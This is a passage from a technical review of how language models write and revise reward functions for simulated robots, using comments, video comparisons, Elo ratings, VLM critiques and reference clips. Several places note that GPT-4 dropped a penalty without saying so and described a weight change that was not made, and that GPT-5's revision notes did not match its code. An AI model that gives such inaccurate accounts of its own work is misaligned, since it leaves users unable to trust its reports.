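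| 4 | Penalty for unequal use of the legs; reward set to −1 when the torso rotates fast | Low-torso penalty and height bonus gone | The low-torso penalty was missing |
| 5 | Low-torso penalty | Height bonus still gone | |

The duck walk arose because GPT-4's bonus for an upright torso, in the second reward, measured how close the torso's axis was to vertical. A humanoid can waddle in a deep squat with its back perfectly vertical, so the bonus did not discourage this gait. When the person asked for upright running, GPT-4 doubled the bonus and added the low-torso penalty, but only the penalty could discourage squatting.

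The leg terms were less sound. The second reward adds |q₁ − q₂|, where q₁ and q₂ are the positions of two joints, each scaled from −1 to 1. GPT-4 treated them as the two legs, but they are just the first two of the 21 joints, and the observation code does not name them. In another simulator's version of the humanoid, the first joints listed are in the waist. Even if they were matching joints in the two legs, a fixed difference between them would earn as much as an alternating one.

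After the comment about hopping, GPT-4 subtracted |q₁ + q₂ − 1| as a penalty for unequal use. Together, the two terms give the most reward, 1 point, when one joint is at its upper limit and the other is in the lower half of its range, and they give none when both joints are at 0.5. So even with a correction meant to balance the legs, the humanoid earned more from an uneven pose than from an even one. The jumping penalty had two faults. It used joint forces instead of foot contacts, and it added up a count over all the simulated humanoids and subtracted the same total from each, so it could not distinguish a humanoid that jumped from one that ran.

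The movement still changed after each of the first two comments, and the legs began to alternate. Each round had only one reward and one training run, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the new lines and how much from chance.

### The lost penalty

GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty from the fourth reward without mentioning it. Its explanation described a larger bonus for an upright torso, but the weight stayed the same. GPT-4 restored the penalty when the person asked for it back. Someone who had only watched the video could not have made this request, because it concerned the code. This weakens the idea that the process needs no expertise.

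GPT-4 did not restore the height bonus, which the person had not mentioned, and this made the penalty harsher than before. The third reward function set the reward to −1 and then added the torso's height, so a humanoid with its torso at 0.9 metres received −0.1. Under the fifth function, the same humanoid receives −1.

A short prompt history can explain only part of why GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty from the fourth reward. With Eureka's usual short history, GPT-4 would have seen the penalty but not the complaint that prompted it. The latest comment was about hopping, so GPT-4 could have treated the penalty as any other line it was free to change. But when GPT-4 restored the penalty, it mentioned the "duck walk", a phrase that appears in neither the fourth reward nor the comment on it, so the earlier turns were probably still in the prompt. GPT-4 also rewrites the whole function every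 time, so any line can disappear, however long the history. Checking each new version against a running list of accepted corrections would catch such losses without relying on someone to read the code.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students a video of the corrected runner and one of the best runner from the ordinary Eureka search, in random order. The students had varying experience of reinforcement learning and no part in the project. Fifteen preferred the corrected runner, although its speed was 5.58 against 7.53. If the two had been equally appealing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Those fifteen accepted a slower runner for its better style, assuming they noticed the difference in speed. The correction session needed only five training runs, far fewer than the ordinary search, but the evidence comes from one such session and one video of each policy.

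### Which way up to lie

Xie and colleagues built written feedback from users into Text2Reward. After each training run, the user sees a video and the learning curve, but no code, and writes what should change. GPT-4 then revises the reward function, and a new policy is trained on it.

The simplest case is the Ant that had to lie down. Under the first policy, it lay the opposite way up from what the user wanted, which the instruction had not specified. The user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy produced that position. GPT-4 could not have made this correction from any statistic in the first run, because both positions satisfied the instruction. The user may not have had a preference in mind until they saw the video.

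Comments can also help with tasks that the agent fails outright. To stack one cube on another, a robot arm has to reach a cube, grasp it, place it, let go and leave it at rest. Xie and colleagues gave two rounds of comments on six rewards that GPT-4 had written for this task, three with a worked example in the prompt and three without. In the group with the example, comments raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The gains were smaller where the first reward was poor, which suggests that comments help more when the reward is already nearly adequate. They suggest building rewards for the separate stages first, then adding finer terms through comments.

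They wrote the comments themselves. They looked only at the video and the curve, as the rule required, but they knew how such rewards work and what kind of remark GPT-4 could use. A newcomer who watched the arm fumble a cube might be able to write only that it had failed.

### Picking the best and worst video

A person who cannot explain what is wrong can often still say which of two videos looks better. Older methods use such choices to train a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer, and its output becomes the reward. The network usually starts with no knowledge of the task, so it can need thousands of choices. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced in-context preference learning, which gives the choices to a language model instead.

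In each round, the language model writes six executable reward functions, and one policy trains on each. The person picks the best and worst videos of the trained policies. The model then receives the code behind both and a record of how the values of their reward components changed during training. It also receives the training records of the best rewards from earlier rounds and a description, written by another model, of how each differed from the one before. Eureka gives its model a shorter history. After five rounds, the person picks the overall winner.

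Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round takes nine. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and the final choice adds four, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first simulated the person by using the benchmark's score to pick the best and worst policies. They did not give the language model this score. On the running humanoid, ICPL scored 9.23, while PEBBLE, one of the older methods, scored 3.67 with 49 comparisons and 6.16 with 15,000. Across the tasks, Yu and colleagues estimated that ICPL reduced human effort by a factor of at least 30.

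Much of that saving comes from what the language model learned in training. When it wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, the best scored 8.31 on the humanoid, well above PEBBLE's result with 15,000 comparisons. Choosing the best one still required the score, but feedback during the search raised that score by only about 11 per cent.

Five volunteers then took over from the simulation:

| Best score | No feedback | Simulated choices | Volunteers' choices |
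|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid, running | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand, turning an object | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand, turning an object | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The volunteers' choices produced about two thirds of the gain from the simulated sessions on the Ant, but less than a tenth on the humanoid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers because their sessions used GPT-4o, while the simulated ones used GPT-4.

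One choice on the humanoid task suggests a possible reason for the loss. According to an extract from the ICPL work on HackerNoon, the six policies in the first round scored 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937, but the volunteer could not see these scores. The volunteer correctly identified the worst, a spinning humanoid, then narrowed the rest down to the two fastest and picked the slower one, which scored 4.520. The extract describes this choice as suboptimal. It was suboptimal for speed, but the students who voted for Eureka's corrected runner also chose the slower of two humanoids. The scores don't show whether a viewer misjudged the speeds or preferred the slower runner's style.

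### Jumping like a person

In a second test with people, Yu and colleagues chose the task of making a humanoid "jump like a real human", which no score adequately measures. The most common result was what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and lowers the raised leg late to stay in the air longer. This jump would score well on height off the ground. They found that rewards of this kind improved little in later rounds and did not lead to human-like jumps.

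A volunteer watching the first six videos passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. The volunteer had picked the policy for its potential, which a metric for finished jumps cannot measure.

Yu and colleagues compared this jump with one produced by the best of 180 rewards written without feedback, which a volunteer had also selected by eye. Of 20 new viewers, 17 preferred the ICPL jump. This is better evidence than the running scores that feedback during the search helps, because a person chose the final video in both cases and the method without feedback had plenty of candidates.

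### Ratings as fitness

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) uses many people's choices to guide a larger search. It redefines the success metric F to return a number and a piece of text for a policy, both of which come from people. Raters watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that are satisfactory or need work.

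The number is an Elo score, the kind that ranks chess players. Every policy starts at 1,500. When policy A meets policy B, its expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

where σ_A and σ_B are their current scores. A's score then changes by 32 times the difference between its actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and E. Between two equal policies, the winner gains 16 points. A policy at 1,600 that meets one at 1,400 gains only about 8 by winning and loses about 24 by losing. Hazra and colleagues prefer this to asking for marks out of ten, because people use such scales differently and would have to readjust them as the policies improved.

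Unlike Eureka, REvolve keeps a population of rewards, divided into 13 groups. In each generation, GPT-4 writes 16 new rewards, either by altering one component of an existing reward or by combining components from two. Its prompt includes the boxes that raters ticked, and high-scoring rewards are more likely to serve as parents. A new reward stays if its policy scores at least the average of its group. Ten raters judged 20 pairs each in every generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations and about 23 to 31 hours of footage.

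In one example from the driving task, raters were satisfied with everything except the smoothness of the steering. The existing bonus was exp(−s/0.1), where s is the spread of the last four steering commands and a constant is set to 1. GPT-4 squared the ratio to give exp(−(s/0.1)²). This raises the bonus from 0.61 to 0.78 at a spread of 0.05 and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02 at a spread of 0.2. The change leaves room for small corrections and penalises jerky steering, but it also means that a very erratic driver gains almost nothing by steering slightly more smoothly.

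Hazra and colleagues then had new raters compare the best policies from five sources: REvolve and a version of Eureka, both guided by people; the same two searches guided by an automatic score; and an expert's hand-written reward.

| Elo score from new raters | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, people | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| Eureka, people | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
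| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

In driving, where a human driver scored 1,586, the type of search mattered at least as much as the feedback. For the humanoid, replacing the automatic score with human feedback added 123 points to Eureka and 72 to REvolve, while switching from Eureka to REvolve with human feedback added only 29. The automatic scores may explain the difference. The driving score already combined speed, position on the road and collisions, while the humanoid's score was just its average speed, or zero if it fell, so people may have had more to add.

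By the formula, a 29-point gap means raters would choose REvolve's humanoid over Eureka's about 54 per cent of the time, so the lead is slight. The comparison also covers only two complete searches per method.

The human-guided humanoid was also faster, reaching a speed of 5.67, versus 4.71 for the best humanoid from the automatic REvolve search. Better style does not always reduce speed, and in this case people's choices may have led the search to better reward functions.

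Surprisingly little of the winning code concerns style. The task description specified human-like movement, but the humanoid's reward has only three terms: a bonus for speed, a penalty for a torso height outside the range of 1 to 2 metres, and a penalty on the variance of the four numbers that encode the torso's orientation. None of these terms refers to the arms or legs. The orientation penalty is about 0.009 for an upright torso, compared with a speed bonus of about 0.76 at the final speed, and it drops to zero for a torso rotated by 120 degrees in a particular direction.

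The driving reward, as printed, appears to have a sign error. A car outside the target range of 9 to 10.5 metres per second gets the full reward of 1 no matter how it steers, as long as it does not crash or drop below 4.5 metres per second.

The raters, then, chose policies whose good qualities were mostly absent from the code. This is a strength, since raters can select for style even when nobody manages to write it down. But training again from the same reward might produce a different gait. For driving, Hazra and colleagues retrained in two new environments, where their reward beat Eureka's on the automatic score. In heavy traffic, though, the cars lasted an average of only 135 of 1,000 steps. The researchers did not repeat the retraining test for the humanoid, which had only one environment.

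### Comments or comparisons

| | Eureka with comments | Text2Reward, stacking cubes | ICPL | REvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained in one search | 5 | 3 | 30 | 112 |
| Input from people | 4 comments | 2 comments | 49 comparisons | 1,400 comparisons, with ticked boxes |

A comment carries more information than a choice. "The torso is very low" identifies the quantity to change and the direction, and GPT-4 could turn it into one line of code. Choosing the best and worst of six videos gives one of 30 possible answers, none of which includes a reason. The model has to infer which difference between the two rewards produced the better movement, when the cause may have been luck in training. A comment can also request something that no video shows yet, whereas choices are limited to what the policies happen to do. Yu and colleagues found that their results depended on how varied the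 first six rewards were, and they name written explanations as a likely improvement.

Comments have to be turned into reward code, however, and the humanoid session shows how much can go wrong in that step. With comparisons, people judge the behaviour itself, so their feedback is still useful when the reward code measures the wrong thing. Comparisons also suit qualities that people recognise but cannot put into words. Hazra and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. In their method, people also tick boxes to give reasons for their choices, but the boxes cover only reasons that the designers thought of in advance.

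People also disagree. A quarter of the students preferred Eureka's faster runner, and three of 20 viewers preferred the jump made without feedback. An Elo score combines these preferences into one ranking, which may suit nobody if raters want different things. Using a single commentator avoids this problem, but the result then reflects one person's taste. Raters also make mistakes when long sessions tire them. REvolve keeps sessions short by limiting each rater to 20 pairs, but it then needs many raters.

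Some qualities are hard to see in a video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a four-legged robot had to follow random speed commands, because volunteers could not tell from a video whether it matched the commanded speed. Speed error is easy to compute, so a metric works better for this task. They propose combining partial metrics with people's choices.

People can give either kind of feedback only after training. ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds. One generation of REvolve took about 24 hours for the humanoid and 50 for driving on 16 GPUs, so seven generations of driving took about two weeks. Yu and colleagues suggest training one agent continuously while the reward changes, which would shorten the wait. But the agent would keep habits from earlier rewards, and a person watching it could not be sure which reward had produced them.

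## Video critiques that guide the next revision

Watching and comparing videos takes people a lot of time, so several newer systems have a VLM do it instead. After each training run, the VLM looks at recordings of the policy and describes what is wrong, and a language model uses this critique to revise the reward. The reward is still code, so the VLM runs only between training runs and does not slow training down. The level runner and the hopper look quite different on video, even though they produce the same statistics in Eureka's reflection.

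### Reward Design Agent, step by step

RDA, the system that Lee and colleagues compared with Eureka, uses GPT-5 throughout its search:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment code and a picture of the scene. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of components that correspond to the subtasks.
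3. One policy trains on each reward function. Training may start from the best policy of the previous round to save time.
4. RDA records three rollouts of each policy. For each rollout, GPT-5 gets up to 20 images along with the values of the reward components. It describes the behaviour in each subtask, scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives reasons. The prompt asks it to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling.
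5. RDA averages the scores over subtasks and rollouts, and keeps the reward function with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask. It then writes new reward functions that change the old one to address the main failure.

After five rounds, RDA returns the best reward function it has found.

The average in step 5 replaces the success metric F, so the search can select one successful policy over another based on how the policy moves. Success affects the choice mainly through the last subtask, which has the same weight as each of the others.

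### Pushing a package with both hands

Lee and colleagues print one full revision for the package task. The humanoid had trained on a first reward function, and GPT-5 assessed a rollout as follows:

| Subtask | Score | GPT-5's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 | Drops into a crouch soon after the start |
| Walk to the box and get behind it | 1 | Reaches the rear side |
| Place both hands firmly on the rear face | 0.5 | Leans its upper body on the box, with weak and uneven hand contact |
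| Line up body and box with the destination | 1 | The box moves straight towards it |
| Push forward while keeping balance | 0.5 | Pushes steadily in a low posture |
| Push smoothly towards the destination | 0.5 | Slows down near the goal |
| Stop within 0.1 metres of the destination | 0.5 | Stops close by without registering success |

The average is 0.64. GPT-5 concluded that the rewards for forward motion had outweighed the reward for hand contact. It reworded the third subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face, with continuous contact during the push, then changed the code to match.

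The new code gives each hand a score

h = exp(−5d) / (1 + exp(10p))

where d is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the rear face. The quantity p is the hand's position along the direction of the push, measured from the centre of the box and negative behind it. The gate b is the lower of the two hand scores. If v is the forward speed of the box and D its distance from the destination, the rewards for pushing and for progress are

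b(1 − exp(−v)) and b exp(−D)

The first reward function also had a gate, but it used the average of the two hands, so one good hand could partly make up for a bad one. The gate applied to the terms for forward speed but not to the reward for progress towards the destination, which the humanoid could earn with its torso.

The revision is meant to reward forward motion only while both hands touch the box, but the code measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face. A palm planted on that face 20 centimetres to one side of the centre scores 0.36, while a hand in the air 20 centimetres behind the centre scores 0.37. The box is an 80-centimetre cube on the floor, so a hand scores highest only 40 centimetres above the ground. A palm on the centre line at a height of 70 centimetres scores 0.22. The new gate therefore favours a humanoid that bends or crouches, although GPT-5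 had just marked the humanoid down for crouching.

GPT-5's critique has a similar weakness. As evidence of weak contact, it cites hand-contact values of 0.14 and 0.25 early in the push and notes that they never came close to 1. But two palms planted 40 centimetres apart at mid-height would score only 0.51 under the first function's formula and 0.36 under the second. A value well below 1 is therefore poor evidence of weak contact, and the images have to support that claim.

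It is also unclear whether the requirement to use hands came from the instruction or from GPT-5. The instruction in the main text specifies only "maintain contact", which could be done with a torso. The appendix has a longer version that mentions both hands. If GPT-5 received the short version, it added the hands when it wrote the subtasks, and the critique then enforced GPT-5's interpretation of the task.

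Alignment on this task still rose from about 0.30 to 0.68 after the policy reached full success, while Eureka's alignment was 0.28. The policy reached full success in the first or second round (the paper gives both), so a search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve after the early rounds.

### Results and ablation

On the 12 ManiSkill tasks, RDA averaged 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, slightly above Eureka's 0.87 on both. On the four HumanoidBench tasks, it averaged 0.70 for alignment and 0.42 for success, against Eureka's 0.47 and 0.52. Better alignment came with a lower success rate there, and the individual tasks vary widely:

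| HumanoidBench task | RDA alignment | RDA success |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Package | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Door | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The basketball alignment score is the judge's error mentioned earlier. Without that task, RDA's lead in alignment over Eureka falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

RDA's lead over Eureka on ManiSkill comes from two tasks. RDA's alignment was 1.00 on standing a peg upright, while Eureka's was less than half that, and only RDA managed to plug in a charger at all. Eureka averaged slightly higher on the other ten tasks, 0.96 against 0.94. Video feedback therefore made a large difference on a few tasks and little or none on most of the short ones.

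To find out which parts of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time. They averaged results over two tasks, the charger and the package, with three training seeds:

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Starting from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adding video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

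On the two tasks compared, video analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. RDA had some of its largest leads on these tasks, so the average effect over all 16 would be smaller. RDA also uses the VLM's scores to select candidates, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better selection and how much from better revisions.

The evidence that subtasks help is weaker than it appears in the table. Lee and colleagues say that subtasks raised success from 0.83 to 1.00, mainly on the charger task. But in their results for individual tasks, RDA succeeds at a rate of 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package. These average to 0.83, the same as the rate they report without subtasks.

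### Keeping a record of past experiments

RDA's prompt for revising a reward includes one earlier reward function and its critique. If a similar change made the gait worse two rounds before, GPT-5 has no record of it. ROOT, by Sadikoglu and colleagues, keeps every experiment, including failures, in a tree. Each entry contains the reward code, the trained policy, the plan behind the change, the training statistics, the video critique and a short note on the lesson. Links connect each reward to its revisions, and the search can return to an old reward if later changes to it went badly.

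Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses each new experiment through three roles. A Proposer reads the tree, picks a reward to revise and suggests a change with a hypothesis that the next run can test. Its instructions define a branch as stuck if at least two revisions brought no improvement. A Critic must then name at least one experiment that the Proposer overlooked and one flaw in the plan. After some rounds of debate, a Strategist decides what to do and writes out the formulas and the range for each coefficient. The Strategist has to give complete instructions because the model that writes the code does not see the debate.

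ROOT trains a policy from scratch on the resulting reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the rollouts from several camera angles and describes how they differ from the requested behaviour. ROOT then adds the result to the tree. When the budget runs out, ROOT compares the descriptions and returns the policy that seems to match the task best.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks. Five were the trot, pace and canter for the four-legged Go2 robot and the spider and crab gaits for the Ant. In the other two, Hopper and HalfCheetah had to move forward as fast as possible. Three VLMs that had no part in the search rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the strongest of five rival methods.

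The strongest rival was Language to Rewards, the template method from 2023. No rival did well on every task, but on most tasks at least one came close to ROOT. The best rival scores for each task average 4.03. ROOT had a large lead over the best rival score only on the crab gait, where it scored 4.44 against 3.67.

People also compared pairs of videos for the crab, spider and canter gaits. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT to its rivals in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage even on tasks chosen for their style.

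ROOT's trot also worked on a real Go2 without further training. Over seven or eight trials, the diagonal pairs of legs kept alternating. The robot's joints moved less abruptly and its stepping rhythm was more regular than under the manufacturer's controller, although that controller synchronized diagonal feet more closely.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested the value of the tree and the videos by removing the history, then the video feedback as well. The figures below are averages for the crab, spider and canter gaits. They measured accuracy from foot contacts in the simulator.

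| Version of ROOT | Accuracy | Alignment (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.2% | 3.98 |
| No history | 10.7% | 2.80 |
| No history and no video feedback | 1.9% | 1.84 |

The drop without history is very large. But the experiment did not test a version that keeps the history and removes the videos, so it cannot show how much video feedback adds to the full system. A tree that held only statistics and foot-contact measurements might do nearly as well, or much worse.

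The three seeds behind each accuracy figure also vary only the rollouts of one selected policy and do not repeat the search, so an unlucky search would look the same as a bad method. On the same three gaits, Text2Reward averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy with neither a tree nor video feedback. LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded sequences of states and actions, averaged 52.1 per cent. ROOT had higher alignment ratings than either, but its accuracy was within reach of simpler methods, which is a reason for caution.

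### Critiques from models and from people

*VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) uses small open models for a similar loop. One model writes the code and another acts as critic. The critic can use a description of the rollout from a person or a model given the video. In the test, a simulated lander had to touch down safely between two poles. Over ten runs, rewards revised after one round of video feedback had success rates 18.33 per cent higher on average than rewards without it. The comparison appears to be with unrevised first attempts, so some of the gain may come from simply having a second attempt.

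VIRAL also lets a user state the goal with an annotated picture, such as one with a path drawn across the screen. Twenty-five people rated how well the behaviour followed the goal. Goals given only as pictures averaged 2.14 out of 5, lower than goals given as text. But in two of the four environments, a swimmer and a motorway driver, the best-rated videos from picture goals scored slightly higher than the best from text goals.

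In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) directly compared critiques from a person with critiques from a model. (The first author is Michel Ma, who did not work on Eureka.) The researchers aimed to match GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent for the racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which has no ready metric.

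In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents using video and recorded driving data, and a statistical model turned the ten comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers wrote comments on the top agent for the next round. A language model wrote the comments in a second version, and a third kept the human comments but tried only one reward function per round.

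| Version, ten searches each | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Person's comments, five agents per round | 10 | 3 |
| Person's comments, one agent per round | 8 | 1 |
| Model's comments, five agents per round | 3 | 1 |

An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Without a person, most searches produced agents that exceeded this limit. One of those searches still produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, so the model's comments could work but were unreliable.

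The VLM did better at choosing between agents. Given both video and driving data, it agreed with people who knew the game 74 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent at which those people agreed with each other. Its agreement was 71 per cent when it used the driving data alone and 63 per cent when it used video alone, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Adding video to the data therefore helped only slightly, even though the people had judged from video only.

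Ma and colleagues also had the system find two unusual driving styles, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that a single search was enough for each. Both styles are easy to recognise on video and fairly easy to calculate from a car's speed and heading, which probably helped.

### When subtask rewards conflict

Splitting an instruction into subtasks makes a critique more specific, but the rewards for the subtasks can conflict. In the basketball task, the humanoid has to catch a ball and then throw it into the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the catching reward discouraged the humanoid from exploring throws. Presumably, the humanoid can keep collecting the catching reward while it holds the ball, but loses that reward when it takes a shot, which will probably miss. The researchers suggest giving the policy the current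 subtask as an input, so that it can learn different behaviour for each.

The charger task shows a milder conflict. An early policy picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there until time ran out. GPT-5 noted that the reward levelled off close to the socket, so the policy gained little reward by pushing further.

The revised code adds a new reward term, exp(−d/0.01), alongside the existing exp(−d/0.05), where d is the charger's distance in metres from its final position. Both terms have a weight of 2. Moving the charger from 1.6 centimetres away to the success threshold of 0.5 centimetres raises the old term from 0.73 to 0.90 and the new one from 0.20 to 0.61. If the charger is well aligned, this movement now adds about three times as much reward as before.

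The code matches the critique in this case, but GPT-5's printed notes on the revision describe a different change. According to the notes, the distance term was too steep and needed softening. Some of Eureka's revisions also came with summaries that did not match the code.

Selecting by the average subtask score can also favour a robot that fails the task over one that completes it. The hovering robot scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.70. A robot that did the first four subtasks clumsily, at 0.5 each, and then plugged the charger in would average only 0.60. This may be one reason why RDA succeeded only 67 per cent of the time at stacking cubes and at inserting a peg from the side, while Eureka succeeded in nearly every attempt at both.

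### What a critic misses

A VLM receives only some frames of the movement. RDA samples 20 images from a humanoid rollout of up to 500 steps, about one every 25 steps, so a short hop or a brief loss of contact can fall between two of them. *HuGo* (2026), a system that revises a humanoid's control code instead of its reward, has a language model choose the frames. The model writes a small program to search the recorded data for events, such as a distance reaching its minimum, then examines the video around the relevant moments. The feedback still comes from a single rollout, usually a failed one, so it can present a rare accident as a typical fault.

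A VLM's critiques seem to help more when it sees more of the movement. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MoVLR, a system that refines rewards for a simulated human body driven by 700 muscles. A VLM compares each new video with the best so far and criticises the better one, then a separate model edits the reward. The body walked further with rewards from full videos than with rewards from four still frames or from text summaries. Distance walked measures success at the task, though, so this result does not show that the gait looked more natural.

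VLMs can also overrate what they see. *VLAW* (2026) asked a VLM whether robot rollouts had succeeded, and its plain yes-or-no answers included a fair number of false successes. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 produced far fewer. Overrating does particular harm in a search that keeps the highest-rated of several candidates, because an overrated policy is more likely to be kept. MoVLR reduces the risk by asking for several assessments of the same motion.

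Some faults, such as a hand pressing on a box with the wrong force, hardly show in a picture. Measurements can reveal them, and ROOT's Proposer has instructions to trust measurements over the video description when the two disagree about whether a robot fell or moved. RDA gives GPT-5 the values of the reward components to help it find faults that the images miss. However, those values come from the reward function under review, so a component that measures the wrong thing can mislead the critique as well as the training.

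A useful critique also depends on what the critic is told to look for. MoVLR prompts the VLM to look for natural movement, but to leave fine details until the task succeeds. RDA compares the rollout with subtasks that GPT-5 wrote. If neither the instruction nor the subtasks mention a relaxed stride, a stiff one can get full marks. The user who wanted the Ant to lie the other way up could correct it after seeing the video, but a VLM given the same instruction would have had no basis for that correction.

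### The cost of watching

Training policies still takes most of the compute. A full RDA search takes about 20 to 40 GPU-hours on A100s for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. The humanoid search trains 40 policies and produces 120 rollouts for GPT-5 to assess.

Generating fewer candidates per round saves compute but lowers both alignment and success. On the charger and package tasks, Lee and colleagues found that alignment fell from 0.84 with eight candidates to 0.74 with four and 0.46 with one, while success fell from 1.00 to 0.90 and 0.20. A good critique of a single policy therefore does not replace choosing among several.

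Sadikoglu and colleagues measured training compute and model calls on the crab gait and the canter. ROOT used less training compute than Eureka on both and had higher alignment, but it made more calls to language models and VLMs than the other methods that write reward code. CARD, which screens rewards before training, used much less compute than ROOT but had lower alignment.

In Gran Turismo, training one agent in full takes about ten days on an A100 and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues gave each agent in the search a fifth of that training, so the 20 agents in one search would need around 40 days of machine time, not counting the final agent's full training.

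MoVLR is much faster because it does not train a policy. A planner works out the muscle commands for each new reward in five or six minutes, and a full search of 15 rounds takes about two hours. Soedarmadji and colleagues tried to simplify the system by having one model write both the critique and the code. That model often produced invalid or incomplete rewards, and the movement did not improve from round to round.

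## Reference videos and motion data

To critique a rollout, a VLM needs information about how the movement should look, which the instruction may not provide. A person who cannot describe how a dog ambles can easily find a video of it. Zeng and colleagues saw no benefit from asking Eureka for movement "like real dogs", and built Video2Reward to work from such a video.

### From a clip to reward code

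Video2Reward keeps most of Eureka's loop and adds a short clip from the internet that shows two or three full strides:

1. A pose-estimation program finds the joints of the person or animal in a sample of frames and records their positions in the picture.
2. A language model receives these positions as text, together with the environment code and Eureka's usual task sentence, and writes a batch of reward functions.
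3. PPO trains a policy on each function, and the success metric picks the best policy.
4. The system records how the winning robot's joints move in the simulator, projects their paths onto a plane and cuts them into pieces two strides long. It then compares each joint's path with the path of the same joint in the clip, which gives one distance per joint.
5. The language model receives the winning reward, its score and the list of distances, and writes the next batch.

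The text records the movement only coarsely. For the dog clips, the system reads every ninth frame of three seconds of video. At 30 frames per second, that gives ten frames for two or three strides, or about four per stride, so the system can easily miss the moment when a foot lands.

Unlike a person's comment, the distances also don't show the direction of an error. A large distance for the left knee could mean that the knee is too high, too low or too far back, and the language model has to infer which from the coordinates and the code.

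### Comparing movements that are out of step

Two runners with the same style may be at different points in their stride, so comparing them frame by frame can mislead. Dynamic time warping, the measure behind the "like real dogs" comparison, allows for this by pairing up the frames of two recordings in time order. Each frame must have at least one partner and can have several. The first frames must pair with each other, and so must the last. The distance is the smallest total difference between paired frames that any such pairing gives.

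In this invented example, a clip and two robots each show the height of one foot over seven frames:

| | Height of the foot (cm) | Frame-by-frame distance | Warped distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 | | |
| Same step, one frame early | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

In a frame-by-frame comparison, the shuffle looks closer to the clip than the proper step does, because the proper step comes early. Time warping corrects for this by pairing the clip's first two frames with the proper step's first frame, after which the rise and fall match exactly. Warping cannot make the shuffle match, because the shuffling foot never rises above 1 centimetre.

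To find the best pairing, a program fills in a table. If a and b are the two recordings, D(i, j) is the smallest total for the first i frames of a and the first j frames of b:

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min(D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1))

Zeng and colleagues use FastDTW, an approximation of dynamic time warping meant to save time. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates*, found that the exact method is much faster in realistic uses, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

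Warping each joint separately also hides some faults in coordination. If two feet should rise together, but one steps a frame early and the other a frame late, each foot still has a warped distance of 0. Larger shifts usually increase the distance, because the ends of the recordings still have to match. But a trot and a pace differ mainly in which legs move together, and separate distances for each joint are a weak test of whether the right legs do.

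### Results of Video2Reward

Zeng and colleagues compared the trained robots' movements with the clips, averaging the distances over all joints. They also tested a version that received the clip at the start but no distances afterwards.

| Distance from the clip (lower is closer) | Four-legged, ambling | Four-legged, running | Humanoid, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 34.2 | 94.5 | 8.24 |
| Video2Reward without video feedback | 20.4 | 60.1 | |
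| Video2Reward | 17.3 | 28.1 | 7.36 |

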